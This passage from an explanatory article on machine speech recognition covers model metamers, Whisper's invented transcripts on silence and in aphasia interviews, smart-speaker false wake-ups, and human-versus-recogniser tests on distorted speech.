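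Passing the test proves much less. A system that copied its input unchanged would pass without recognising anything, because its only metamer is the original recording. The experiments also did not require listeners to find the metamer and the recording identical. People can hear who is speaking, and a network that only names words may reasonably discard that information.

### What listeners heard

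Feather and colleagues tested two speech networks, each trained to name the word at the midpoint of a two-second clip. CochCNN9 is a fairly simple chain of stages that detect the same patterns at every position in their input. CochResNet50 uses a deeper design from image recognition, with the shortcuts mentioned above. Both start from a cochleagram, a table of sound energy by time and frequency that is much like a mel spectrogram but computed with filters modelled on the cochlea's. The cochleagram computation is fixed, and training sets the parameters of everything after it.

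Feather and colleagues took 400 clips from a collection of *Wall Street Journal* speech, each with a different word to identify. In one clip, "About four million dollars less", the word is "million". They made metamers of the clips at nine stages of CochCNN9 and eight of CochResNet50, counting the cochleagram as a stage in each.

Twenty people listened online after passing checks on their headphones, their attention and their ability to do the task. Each person heard only one version of any clip, so nobody could recognise a garbled word from having already heard it clearly. That left roughly 20 clips per listener for each stage. Listeners typed their answers, which had to come from a list of 793 words, so a random guess would be right about once in 800 attempts.

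In an earlier laboratory version of the test, people identified 86% of the words in natural recordings, and the online listeners did about as well. Metamers from the early stages resembled the original clips, and people could still recognise the words. People's recognition fell markedly for metamers from the later stages of both networks. Those from the last stages sounded like noise, and people nearly always chose the wrong word, but the networks still named the words as they did for natural speech.

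Unlike the bystanders in the 2016 experiments, these listeners had practised the task and knew that every clip was supposed to contain a word, so they can't have missed the words simply because they didn't realise a hiss was meant to be speech.

However, choosing from 793 words is a strict test. A listener who heard enough to narrow the answer to ten words, and then guessed, would score only 10%. When given two options, Lepori and Firestone's listeners did better than chance on garbled commands they could not transcribe, and the same might happen here. Feather and colleagues checked people's wrong answers about images for signs of partial recognition, but found no reliable pattern for the late stages, which suggests that viewers were mostly guessing. A two-choice listening test would better measure how much of the speech survives in the sounds.

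### Blaming the front end or the training

The results from the early stages largely rule out the front end as the cause of the mismatch. A cochleagram discards some of the sound's fine detail, so many different waveforms produce the same cochleagram. Metamers matched at that stage can differ from the recording in all the discarded detail, but people still recognised the words. This fits the earlier argument that speech rebuilt from an 80-band mel spectrogram should be intelligible. The results don't rule out the 13 cepstral coefficients used by older recognisers, which keep much less detail.

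The main divergence must therefore arise in the later stages, whose parameters come from training. Training could be the cause, but the design of a stage also limits what it can preserve. Feather and colleagues found that a hand-designed model of hearing, which uses no learned features, also produced speech metamers that people could not recognise. This model describes a sound by averages over time. The earlier experiments with rain and applause suggest that the brain uses such averages too, but it must keep more information to recognise words. So the brain may still use the features of a model that fails the test, but those features are not enough to explain how people recognise speech.

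Comparing networks that have the same design but different training gives better evidence about learning. Feather and colleagues did this with adversarial training. Each training step adds a small change to the input, calculated to push the network towards a wrong answer, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. They changed the waveform for some networks and the cochleagram for others.

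Changing the waveform during training made the metamers more recognisable than ordinary training did in four of five comparisons, the exception being one version of CochResNet50. Changing the cochleagram during training helped more, and did so in every comparison. Random changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit, so added noise during training does not explain the improvement.

Feather and colleagues plot the recognition scores as curves and report the size of the gain as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that the change in training explains once other known sources of variation are set aside. It was above 0.33 in the four successful waveform comparisons and above 0.84 in all the cochleagram comparisons. The benefit of cochleagram training was therefore large compared with the unexplained variation in the scores, but partial eta squared doesn't measure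 how many more words people recognised. Many of the late-stage sounds remained unrecognisable even after the best training.

A network's design can also create invariances that people lack. Many networks shrink their data between stages by keeping, say, every second number. The sequences 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 then both become 1, 1, so a rapid ripple becomes identical to a steady level. Engineers call this aliasing. Averaging neighbouring numbers before discarding any would keep the two distinct, giving ½, ½ for the ripple and 1, 1 for the steady level. When Feather and colleagues added this kind of smoothing to an image network, people recognised the metamers from its middle stages much better, but those from its final stage hardly better.

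Adversarial training helps, but "we don't really know why it has that effect," Feather says in *Study*, a McGovern Institute news article about the work.

### Noise to people and to other networks

Feather and colleagues tested whether networks trained on the same words discard the same information by giving each network's metamers to the other networks. For sound, they used seventeen networks, all variants of the two designs with the same kind of cochlea-like front end.

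The other networks tended to fail on the same sounds as people did. A metamer preserves what its own network uses, but the rest of the sound is left random, so any person or other network that relies on the rest will fail to recognise it. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the divergence comes from invariances specific to a single network. These can arise because many different sets of parameters can fit the training data equally well, and networks with different parameters may agree on ordinary speech but not on a synthetic hiss.

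The evidence is a little weaker for sound than for images. The news article says that other networks recognised metamers as poorly as people did, but Feather and colleagues report that metamers from the ordinary CochResNet50 carried over to other networks better than those from the comparable image network. They suggest the shared front end may be the reason. They also found a strong correlation between human and network scores, but it covers all the stages together, so part of it must come from early-stage metamers being easy for both people and networks and late-stage ones being hard for both.

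Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. The training probably removed some of the network's peculiarities rather than adding new ones, since new ones should not have helped the other networks.

A later experiment with images supports this explanation. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) adjusted each metamer to several networks in turn so that it matched all of them. This should preserve whatever any of the networks relies on. With four convolutional networks, a type similar to the two speech networks, even late-stage metamers became recognisable. With four transformers, the type of network that Whisper uses, they did not. But the study measured recognition with other networks and image-quality scores instead of human viewers, so the result is weaker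 evidence about what people would see.

People might have peculiar invariances too. Each listener could hear "million" in certain noises that sound like "million" to nobody else. To make such sounds, researchers would need access to the activity and connections of a person's brain, similar to the access they had to their networks. *MAME* describes a partial workaround for vision that uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers. Feather and colleagues doubt that peculiar invariances are unavoidable, because fairly simple changes to training and design reduced them in networks. That is a reasonable argument about recognition systems in general, but it doesn't show whether people have these invariances.

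### What other tests miss

A network can resist the small crafted changes behind hidden commands and still have metamers that people can't recognise. To resist small changes to a clear recording of the word "about", it must give the label "about" to every sound that people can't distinguish from the recording. It can do this and still give the same label to thousands of hisses that sound nothing like the recording. Feather and colleagues therefore did not know in advance whether adversarial training, which targets small changes, would make metamers more recognisable.

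Adversarial training did help, but the networks that best resisted small changes did not necessarily have the most recognisable metamers. Across the seventeen speech networks, resistance and recognisability had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect relation. Nearly all of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training, and there was no obvious relation among those that had it. Two image networks resisted small changes equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other.

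Comparisons with brain activity also fail to reveal the problem. Networks of this kind were the best available predictors of how the auditory cortex responds to sound. Feather and colleagues used brain scans of eight people who listened to 165 natural sounds to check whether the networks that best predicted the responses also had the most recognisable metamers. Over the whole auditory cortex, there was practically no correlation (−0.06). In the regions that respond most to speech, the correlation was 0.58, but it was not statistically significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons.

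A likely reason is that these tests use natural sounds, or sounds very close to them, which may rarely vary in the ways a network has learned to ignore. Networks can also miss words that people hear when the sounds are unlike the training data. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) reports that people recognise some heavily distorted speech that none of the tested networks could.

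### From word networks to large recognisers

CochCNN9 and CochResNet50 do a much simpler task than Whisper. They have no decoder to write a sentence and only name the middle word of a clip, chosen from a fixed list. They can discard the surrounding words by their final stages, and people listening to metamers from those stages would then lose the context that helps them fill in unclear speech. Whisper's encoder has to pass on enough information for a complete transcript, so its metamers might preserve more of what people need.

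Results with images give reason to doubt that more training data makes a network's metamers recognisable to people. Feather and colleagues tested five image networks trained on larger datasets, and people's recognition of their metamers still fell towards chance at the late stages. Training on more data tends to make image networks more accurate on unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes. But the more accurate networks did not have more recognisable metamers. The correlations between accuracy and recognisability were −0.16 and −0.17 on two standard tests, neither statistically significant. Whisper's broad training similarly made it more reliable across different recordings, but that alone is not evidence that it ignores only what people ignore.

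*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. For speech, *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) compares more than 40 large models, layer by layer, with people's judgements of how alike two speakers sound. This can show whether a model represents voices in a human-like way, but not whether it would classify a hiss as a word, because the comparison uses only real speakers' voices.

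The noise-like sounds are also unlikely to arise by accident, because nothing would make a door hinge or a fan produce the one pattern among countless others that matches "million" at a late stage of a particular network. The researchers made these sounds using every parameter of a network and fed them in as files. An attacker could search for such a pattern, as Carlini's group did with Sphinx, but a sound that exploits one network's peculiarities may fail on another. It would also have to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room, which these experiments did not test.

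Feather and colleagues suggest that changing what a network is trained to do might solve the problem. Perhaps the brain represents the speaker's voice and the word separately, so that either can change without affecting the other, rather than discarding the voice to recognise the word. A network trained only to name words doesn't need to keep any other information. Training it on several tasks at once, such as identifying both the word and the speaker, might make it retain more of what people hear. They also expect models that learn how likely a sound is, given a word, to do better than models that only learn how likely a word is, given the sound. A model of the first kind could assign a hiss a low probability under every word in its vocabulary, but Feather and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to build one that recognises speech or images as well as people do.

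## Words reported where nobody spoke them

Recognisers sometimes find words in ordinary sounds that nobody designed to fool them, though a creaking hinge is unlikely to match "million" by accident. Some write whole sentences when a room is silent or a dog barks. Smart speakers are supposed to wait for a name such as "Alexa", but they sometimes activate when a television character says something similar.

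### How a decoder fills a silence

A hallucinated transcript is text that nobody said and that has no connection with the sounds in the recording. Writing "this guy" for "the sky" is mishearing, a different error, because the recogniser has at least used those sounds. The two errors can be hard to tell apart, so Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper on recordings without speech, where any words it produced must be hallucinated.

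For each token it writes, Whisper's decoder divides a total probability of 1 among all the tokens in its vocabulary, including the one that ends the text. Whisper can return an empty transcript only if the decoder picks the end token at the first step. Suppose that, for a recording of an empty room, the end token gets 30%, "Thank" gets 35% and thousands of other tokens share the rest. None of these is likely, but a program that always takes the most probable token writes "Thank". The decoder also bases its predictions on the text it has already written, so "you" may now get 95%, and the transcript reads "Thank you" although nobody spoke.

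If the text then ends with a probability of 80%, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.35 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 27%. The empty transcript is more probable, at 30%, and a decoder that compares several candidates might find it. But when Barański and colleagues tested Whisper on speech mixed with other sounds, keeping three candidates instead of one raised the share of transcripts with hallucinated text from about 20% to 28%. Considering too few candidates is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

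Of the hallucinated outputs that Barański and colleagues collected from Whisper, 25% were "thank you" and 10% were "thanks for watching". A credit line for a community of volunteer subtitlers appeared more than 500 times. The researchers conclude that Whisper learned these phrases from video captions. Captions often thank viewers or credit a subtitler while music plays or nobody speaks, so training on them would pair silence with text. Early Whisper models invented speaker names for a similar reason. The caption explanation is plausible, but the phrases are the only evidence for it, because OpenAI has not published the training recordings.

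### Invented sentences in interviews

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when people are talking. They used nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with and without aphasia. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to express oneself. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

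The researchers found invented text by running each segment through Whisper twice. One person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts got this nearly right, but the first added text about a mixing bowl of softened butter, and the second added text about an egg wash. Text that changes so much between runs is unlikely to come from the recording. The researchers picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the person had spoken, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that is the same in both transcripts.

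Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts to be harmful, or about one in every 200 transcripts overall. Half of these contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. Others contained invented names, relatives or illnesses, or phrases typical of a video presenter directing people to a website. In one case, a person described a boy with an umbrella, and the transcript added a passage about a killer with a "terror knife".

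The word error rate doesn't separate this problem from other errors because it counts every wrong word equally. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". When the recogniser adds a fluent sentence, the reader has no similar clue that nobody said it.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and in 1.2% of those from other speakers. The researchers suspected pauses, since 41% of the average recording of a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. In their statistical model, raising the share of silence from 15% to 41% increases the odds of invented text by about 28%, while each extra word spoken increases them by about 6%. Within each group, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4%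 against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia). So pauses matter, but something else about these recordings probably contributes too.

In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinated text. In the spring, these segments had failed in 83% of runs, so the drop is too large to be chance. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to an update to Whisper the month before. They also sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen the segments because Whisper failed on them, so this test would have missed a service that failed just as often on other segments.

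Even a fault limited to Whisper would have affected many people. Fortune (2024) quoted an engineer at Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, as saying that developers had built Whisper into everything from call centres to voice assistants.

### Recordings with no speech in them

Barański and colleagues assembled 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, weather and other sounds, and removed anything whose label suggested a voice or music. They also added artificial noise and pure silence. Whisper large-v3, a version from late 2023, produced words for 40.3% of the files. The 1.4% in the interviews is much lower because nearly every segment contained clear speech, which usually determines the text.

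The type of sound made little difference, with rates between 31 and 49% for all six main categories the researchers compared. Length mattered much more. When they cut or repeated 200 recordings to make clips of different lengths, Whisper wrote words for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the thirty-second clips. It also tended to write different text for the same sound at different lengths, which makes it hard to argue that Whisper mistakes a particular noise for a particular phrase.

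Later tests found higher rates. In the company preprint *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) reports that large-v3 wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of room noise, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate was 100% in every group. Zolkepli let Whisper guess the language and stopped the software from trying again with more random choices when the first attempt looked poor. Barański and colleagues told Whisper to expect English and left most settings unchanged. The two studies also used different sounds, so their rates don't show that Whisper became worse.

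A developer who tests only on standard speech collections could easily miss the problem, because they show little sign of it. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for two clear symptoms: words where a voice-activity detector found no speech, and the same token repeated at least six times in a row. In AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube sound, 55% of clips had one of these symptoms. The rate was 0.4% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but keeps only the stretches where somebody talks, and 0.01% in a collection of carefully selected clean speech.

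Recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also write words when given only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper model, tested four of them on a set of noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of the files, Funasr-ASR for 29% and a version of Qwen2-Audio for 36%. The paper describes these as fine-tuned models, so the original versions may behave differently.

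### Teaching a recogniser to write nothing

The simplest remedy is to remove the silence before Whisper receives it. To test this, Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed perfectly and added up to 30 seconds of other sounds before the speech, after it or both. Whisper's word error rate on the altered recordings was 105%. A good voice-activity detector, which cut out the stretches without speech, reduced this to 8.0%. Deleting repetitions and known hallucinated phrases from the finished transcript instead reduced it to 17.1%, and using both methods reduced it to 6.5%.

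A list of banned phrases can remove words that people actually said. Barański and colleagues therefore left common expressions off their list, including "thank you", the most frequent hallucination.

These methods leave Whisper unchanged. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) examined its internal activity. They found that a weighted sum of the values in the encoder could help identify recordings that would lead to hallucinated text. The encoder therefore passes on some evidence that a recording contains nothing to transcribe, but the decoder makes poor use of it. By adjusting the internal activity while Whisper ran, they cut the hallucination rate on non-speech sounds from 87% to 27% for large-v3 and from 73% to 14% for a smaller version. Errors on real speech increased slightly.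 *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech.

Developers can also retrain a recogniser on recordings whose correct transcript is empty, but it may learn to write less in general. Zolkepli tested for this with clips in which a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper often hallucinates, such as "thank you for watching". A good recogniser should write these phrases when somebody says them and write nothing for a clip without a voice.

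| Model | Writes words for clips without a voice | Recovers phrases really spoken | Word error rate on LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Whisper turbo, a faster version | 100% | 68.0% | 3.5% |
| Turbo, retrained by a Malaysian group | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% |
| Large-v3, retrained mostly on clips without speech | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| The same, with spoken phrases added | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

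Zolkepli built this set largely from clips on which large-v3 had already failed, so the figures near 100% in the first column do not describe everyday use. The comparison between models is more useful. The Malaysian model, whose training included sounds without speech, produced far fewer invented words but also missed more than half of the real phrases. An excessive tendency to output nothing may not be the only reason it missed them, since most of the phrases were in languages other than English and this model had lost much of its ability outside Malay and English.

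The last two rows give a fairer comparison because the two models differ only in their training recordings. Adding spoken phrases greatly improved the recognition of real ones, but at these settings the model also invented text more often than the one trained without them. However, in 31 of the 33 pairs that Zolkepli trained, the added phrases also reduced invented text. The last model in the table wrote words for only one of the 42 clips of room noise, compared with 26 for the original.

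This is promising, but synthetic voices produced both the training and test phrases, and Zolkepli acknowledges that a model may partly have learned to recognise the generator. Retraining also raised the model's average character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, from 0.31 to 0.40 across 58 languages.

### When a smart speaker hears its name

Before any transcription begins, a smart speaker can detect a word that nobody spoke. To avoid sending every conversation to the manufacturer, it runs a small program that detects only a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) found that an Amazon Echo's detector for "Computer" took up less than two megabytes.

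The Echo's detector gives each stretch of sound a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the wake word. A score above 0.57 wakes the device. Lowering this threshold helps the Echo detect the wake word across a noisy room, but also lets more similar-sounding words wake it. No threshold can prevent both missed wake words and false alarms if some mumbled wake words score lower than some similar phrases on television. While the Echo plays music, the threshold drops to 0.43, presumably because the music makes the owner's voice harder to detect.

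When the Echo wakes, it sends the sound to a larger recogniser on Amazon's servers, which checks for the wake word again. If the server rejects the match, the recording stops after one or two seconds. If the server also mistakes the sound for the wake word, the Echo can easily send ten seconds or more of conversation.

To count such mistakes, Schönherr and colleagues put eleven smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof room, about a metre from a loudspeaker that played television series, news and collections of recorded speech. Light sensors on the devices detected when they woke. The researchers played everything twice, replayed each suspicious passage ten times and discarded cases in which someone had said the wake word or a related word. These are the counts for the English wake words.

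| Wake word | False wake-ups, 120 hours of TV series | False wake-ups, 288 hours of all recordings |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 94 | 197 |
| "Alexa" | 31 | 99 |
| "Computer" | 31 | 77 |
| "Amazon" | 38 | 57 |
| "Echo" | 18 | 43 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 3 | 16 |
| "Hey Siri" | 2 | 8 |

The servers' second check missed about half of the mistakes for most wake words, but Microsoft's let through only 8 of the 197 for Cortana.

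Many of the phrases that caused false matches sound like the wake word. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" woke the Echo whose wake word is "Computer", and "a city" woke Siri. Schönherr and colleagues measured this similarity with an edit distance, the number of speech sounds to replace, remove or add to turn one phrase into the other, divided by the number of sounds in the wake word. "Alexa" has six sounds. To get "a lesson", you remove the "k" and add an "n", so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33.

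The researchers tested 50,000 English words in synthetic voices and adjusted the weights given to different sound changes to fit the words that woke the speakers. An added sound mattered much less than a missing or replaced one, so the detectors apparently respond despite extra sounds as long as the expected ones are there. With weights like these, 32 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" woke the device, compared with 17 of the closest 100 when every change counted equally.

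### Television in the living room

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, ran a similar experiment with 134 hours of television from twelve Netflix series, containing about a million words. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, and used a camera to record when the speakers lit up. In the American tests, the Cortana speaker again had the most false wake-ups, with 54 separate ones, or about one for every two and a half hours of television. The paper's headline figure of 0.95 false wake-ups an hour comes from one Echo model during one series, *Riverdale*. Dubois and colleagues say on their website that the published figures replace earlier ones because they have improved their analysis.

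The typical false wake-up lasted up to about four seconds, depending on the device. But a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record part of a private conversation.

The HomePod woke by mistake 51 times in 134 hours in the American tests, but only 8 times in Schönherr's 288 hours. Different counting rules may explain part of the gap. Dubois and colleagues included wake-ups that happened only once, and found that most false wake-ups occurred in fewer than a quarter of the playings. Schönherr and colleagues counted only those they could reproduce, and excluded words related to the wake word. But the Cortana speaker did worse in Schönherr's tests, so the counting rules can't explain everything. The rooms, programmes and software versions differed too. These counts give a rough idea of how often speakers woke by mistake in 2019 and 2020, and newer software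 may behave quite differently.

Dubois and colleagues also found that a device could miss its wake word. The subtitles contained "computer" 60 times, but the Echo that uses it as a wake word responded to only 12 of them. The researchers suspect that Amazon tries to ignore the word when nobody is addressing the device. If so, the detector was often right to ignore "computer", though it also woke for "going camping".

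Even an accurate detector makes noticeable mistakes, because it makes so many decisions. Suppose it wakes by mistake 0.25 times per hour of television, close to Schönherr's rate for "Alexa", and the television is on for four hours every evening. It then wakes by mistake once per evening on average, and if the mistakes occur independently, the chance of at least one on any given evening is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or 63%. A detector that checks the sound ten times a second makes 144,000 decisions in four hours, so even with one mistake, more than 99.999% of its decisions are right.

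The share of wake-ups that are false depends on how often people use the device. Suppose the detector picks up 95% of real commands and wakes by mistake once an evening. In a household that gives ten commands in the evening, about one wake-up in ten is false. In a household that gives only one, about half are false, although the detector is equally accurate in both.

With a stricter threshold, the speaker might wake falsely only 0.05 times an hour, or once every five evenings, but detect only 85% of commands. The household with ten commands would then have to repeat one or two each evening instead of one every other evening. People notice immediately when a speaker fails to respond, but may not notice a light that comes on for two seconds during a film. A manufacturer that relies mainly on complaints therefore has a reason to choose the looser threshold.

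### Silence and near matches

Schönherr and colleagues also played their speakers about six hours of environmental noise, and none of them woke. The noise came from MUSAN, a collection that Barański and colleagues used as one source of sounds for Whisper. A car horn in *The Simpsons* did wake Alexa, and a ringing phone in another series woke the Echo that answers to "Amazon", but speech caused nearly all the false wake-ups.

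The wake-word detector does better with noise because it does nothing by default and responds only to sounds that closely resemble the wake word. Whisper's decoder needs much less evidence to produce text. Its software can estimate the probability that a recording contains no speech and discard the text, but this check is separate, and some companies' systems leave it out.

A person would avoid each error for a different reason. Someone transcribing an empty room can hear that nobody is speaking and that no noise is loud enough to hide a voice. Someone named Alexa might briefly mistake "a lesson" for her name, but the rest of the sentence would correct her, and she would know that a character on television was not talking to her. The small detector on a smart speaker has little of this context.

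Unclear speech seems to make both errors more likely. Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in transcripts of people with aphasia. Dubois and colleagues noticed that Spanish dialogue, mumbling and strong accents often woke smart speakers set to English. The devices woke by mistake more often per word during *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish, than during any other programme.

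## Speech that people follow and recognisers lose

People find it hard to follow a sentence played at three times its normal speed. If the fast sentence is cut into pieces with a short silence after each one, they understand much more of it, although the silences add no information about the words. When Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel tested recognisers in the same way in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, the silences only made the recognisers perform worse.

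A recogniser can fail to recognise speech that people understand, and can also find words in sounds that people hear as noise. Even when it scores as well as a person, it can make quite different mistakes.

### Damaging speech in controlled ways

Since about 1950, psychologists have measured how people's understanding changes as speech becomes more damaged. Adolfi and colleagues tested recognisers built on convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks with the same kinds of damaged speech. They compared the shapes of the recognisers' error curves by eye with human results from earlier experiments. This comparison shows whether people and recognisers fail under the same conditions, but not how many more words one gets right than the other.

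| What happens to the speech | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the samples within each short piece | whether each piece needs its own spectrum | alike: speech is lost once pieces reach about 2 ms |
| Playing each piece backwards | whether the order of events within a piece matters | alike: little harm up to about 50 ms |
| Stretching or compressing the whole sentence | tolerance for unusual speeds | alike: compression does more harm |
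| Averaging the sound over blocks of time and frequency, like pixels | how much detail is needed | alike: less harmful than reversal |
| Joining the envelopes of speech to the fine structure of noise, or the reverse | which of the two carries the words | alike: the number of bands has the same effect |
| Covering alternate pieces with noise | recognising words from glimpses | recognisers differ from each other, and most differ from people |
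| Replacing alternate pieces with silence | the same, with nothing covering the gaps | recognisers differ from each other, and most differ from people |
| Compressing the speech, then spacing it out with silence | whether extra time helps | people recover, and no recogniser does |

If a recorded sentence is cut into 50-millisecond pieces and each piece is played backwards, people still understand it perfectly, even though everything within each piece, including the burst of a "t" or a "k", is in the wrong order. Even with pieces longer than 100 milliseconds, the sentence remains partly intelligible. Abdullah and colleagues made their garbled commands of 2019 partly by reversing short pieces of speech, but reversal alone would not have hidden the words from listeners.

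The similarities in the first five rows could come from where speech carries its information, even if people and recognisers process it differently. If every photograph had its subject in the middle, covering the middle would stop any system from identifying the subject, however it worked. Correlations can also exaggerate the similarity. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9977 between the effects of faster playback on people and on a recogniser, and uses the recogniser as a substitute for human listeners. But any two curves that fall steadily will have a correlation close to 1, even if one falls much further. When playback was slower than normal, people and the recogniser behaved differently.

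The agreement between people and recognisers breaks down when parts of the sentence are missing. If noise or silence covers half of it in one-second gaps, whole words disappear and people do fairly badly. If the gaps last some tens of milliseconds, people hear part of nearly every speech sound and understand almost everything. Some recognisers did worst with noise bursts of about 100 milliseconds and recovered only when the bursts were shorter. A transformer that learned its own features from raw audio came closest to people's scores, but its scores still clearly differed from theirs.

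### Why silence helps people

The last manipulation in the table, repackaging, compresses speech and inserts silence between the pieces. In one version, each quarter of a second of speech is compressed to 83 milliseconds and followed by 167 milliseconds of silence. The sentence lasts as long as the original, but the speech in each piece still runs at three times its original speed. People make the most errors when there is no silence, the fewest when the silence restores the original length, and more again when the gaps are longer than that. Adolfi and colleagues searched the whole range of settings and found no recogniser that improved with the added silence.

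The human result has several possible explanations. The silences bring the rise and fall of the voice's strength back to a normal rhythm, and listeners may use those rises as landmarks. The brain may also take in speech in chunks timed by its own rhythms, in which case the silences give it time to finish one chunk before the next arrives. Or the auditory system may work on two timescales at once, roughly 25 to 50 and 150 to 250 milliseconds, and rely on the slower one when compression has distorted the faster. All three explanations involve something the tested networks lacked, so Adolfi and colleagues conclude that more training or larger networks would probably not be enough.

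Magaro (2024), in *Optimization under ecological realism reproduces signatures of human speech perception*, trained a network on realistic listening conditions, with a simulated cochlea as its input. The network matched people fairly well across a large set of manipulations, and training on the manipulations themselves removed most of the remaining differences. This suggests that training can close more of the gap between networks and people than Adolfi and colleagues expect. But people can follow speech distorted in these ways without having trained on it, and a network that needs examples of each kind of distortion may still fail on a new kind.

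### What people bring to a noisy room

Following one voice while ignoring another is a different skill from understanding damaged speech. Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, compared 40 people with audio-language models. They mixed two three-minute stories, one read by a man and one by a woman, at about the same level. The listener had to follow one reader, then answer multiple-choice questions about both stories. Half of the people were native speakers of Hindi and half of Kannada, and English was everyone's second language. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%.

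| Listener | English, followed / ignored | Hindi, followed / ignored | Kannada, followed / ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.5 / 60.4 | 91.0 / 59.0 | 80.8 / 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 / 82.3 | 97.0 / 82.5 | 88.5 / 82.0 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 85.8 / 84.8 | 83.5 / 82.0 | 73.0 / 70.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71.5 / 73.5 | 34.5 / 31.5 | 22.0 / 20.5 |

In their native languages, people followed the chosen voice better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also learned much less from the other voice, with a difference between the two of 32 percentage points in Hindi and 36 in Kannada. For GPT-4o Audio, the difference was never more than 2.5 points, although it was told to attend to only one voice. Kankanala and colleagues describe this as a superhuman ability, which is fair if the aim is to collect information, but it is a weakness in a device that should obey only one speaker.

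The test also played the same mixture to both ears, so the listeners could not use direction, which is one of the advantages people have in a real room.

Neural networks can listen selectively. The models in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* were given a sample of the target voice and then, when processing a mixture of voices, amplified the features that had been active in the sample. They recognised the target speaker's words about as well as people did. The same things helped both models and people, such as a competing speaker of the other sex, a voice with a regular harmonic series, or voices coming from different directions. Models without this amplification, or with it only at early or late stages, behaved less like people. In *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) found that models located sounds and perceived speech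 more as people do when their simulated nerve fibres fired precisely in step with the sound, as the ear's do.

The melody of a sentence may help people as well. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played Arabic orders and questions in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. People recognised the questions better, perhaps because their pitch rises towards the end. Whisper and the commercial service TurboScribe showed no significant difference between the two. But with only two recognisers, the test could easily have missed a difference, and in the loudest noise both did better on questions too. The paper's results are a better guide to the direction of a difference than to its size, because some of its figures contradict each other. For sighted listeners in the loudest noise, it gives an error rate of 40% overall but 32% for orders and 18% for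 questions.

People also restore speech sounds that a noise has hidden. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026), in *Under the hood*, looked for something similar in wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3. They replaced single sounds with noise or silence in English words and in invented words, which a recogniser cannot complete from its vocabulary. They examined the encoders' internal activity for evidence of how a speaker would have formed the missing sound. In every condition, "n" was easier to identify than "m", "r" or "l". A recogniser can therefore hold some evidence about a damaged sound, but its decoder may still write the wrong word.

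Finally, listeners adapt to foreign accents and heavily compressed speech, as they do to sine-wave speech after a few clear examples. A recogniser's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so processing an hour of audio from one speaker does not make it better at recognising that person's speech the next day.

### Which recordings, and which listeners?

In 1997, recognisers did much worse than people, both on clear speech read in a quiet room and on noisy or telephone speech. Twenty years later, Microsoft claimed to have matched people at transcribing telephone conversations. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) gives the company's error rates as 5.8% for the machine and 5.9% for people on a collection of calls between strangers, and 11.0% for the machine and 11.3% for people on a collection of calls between friends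 and relatives.

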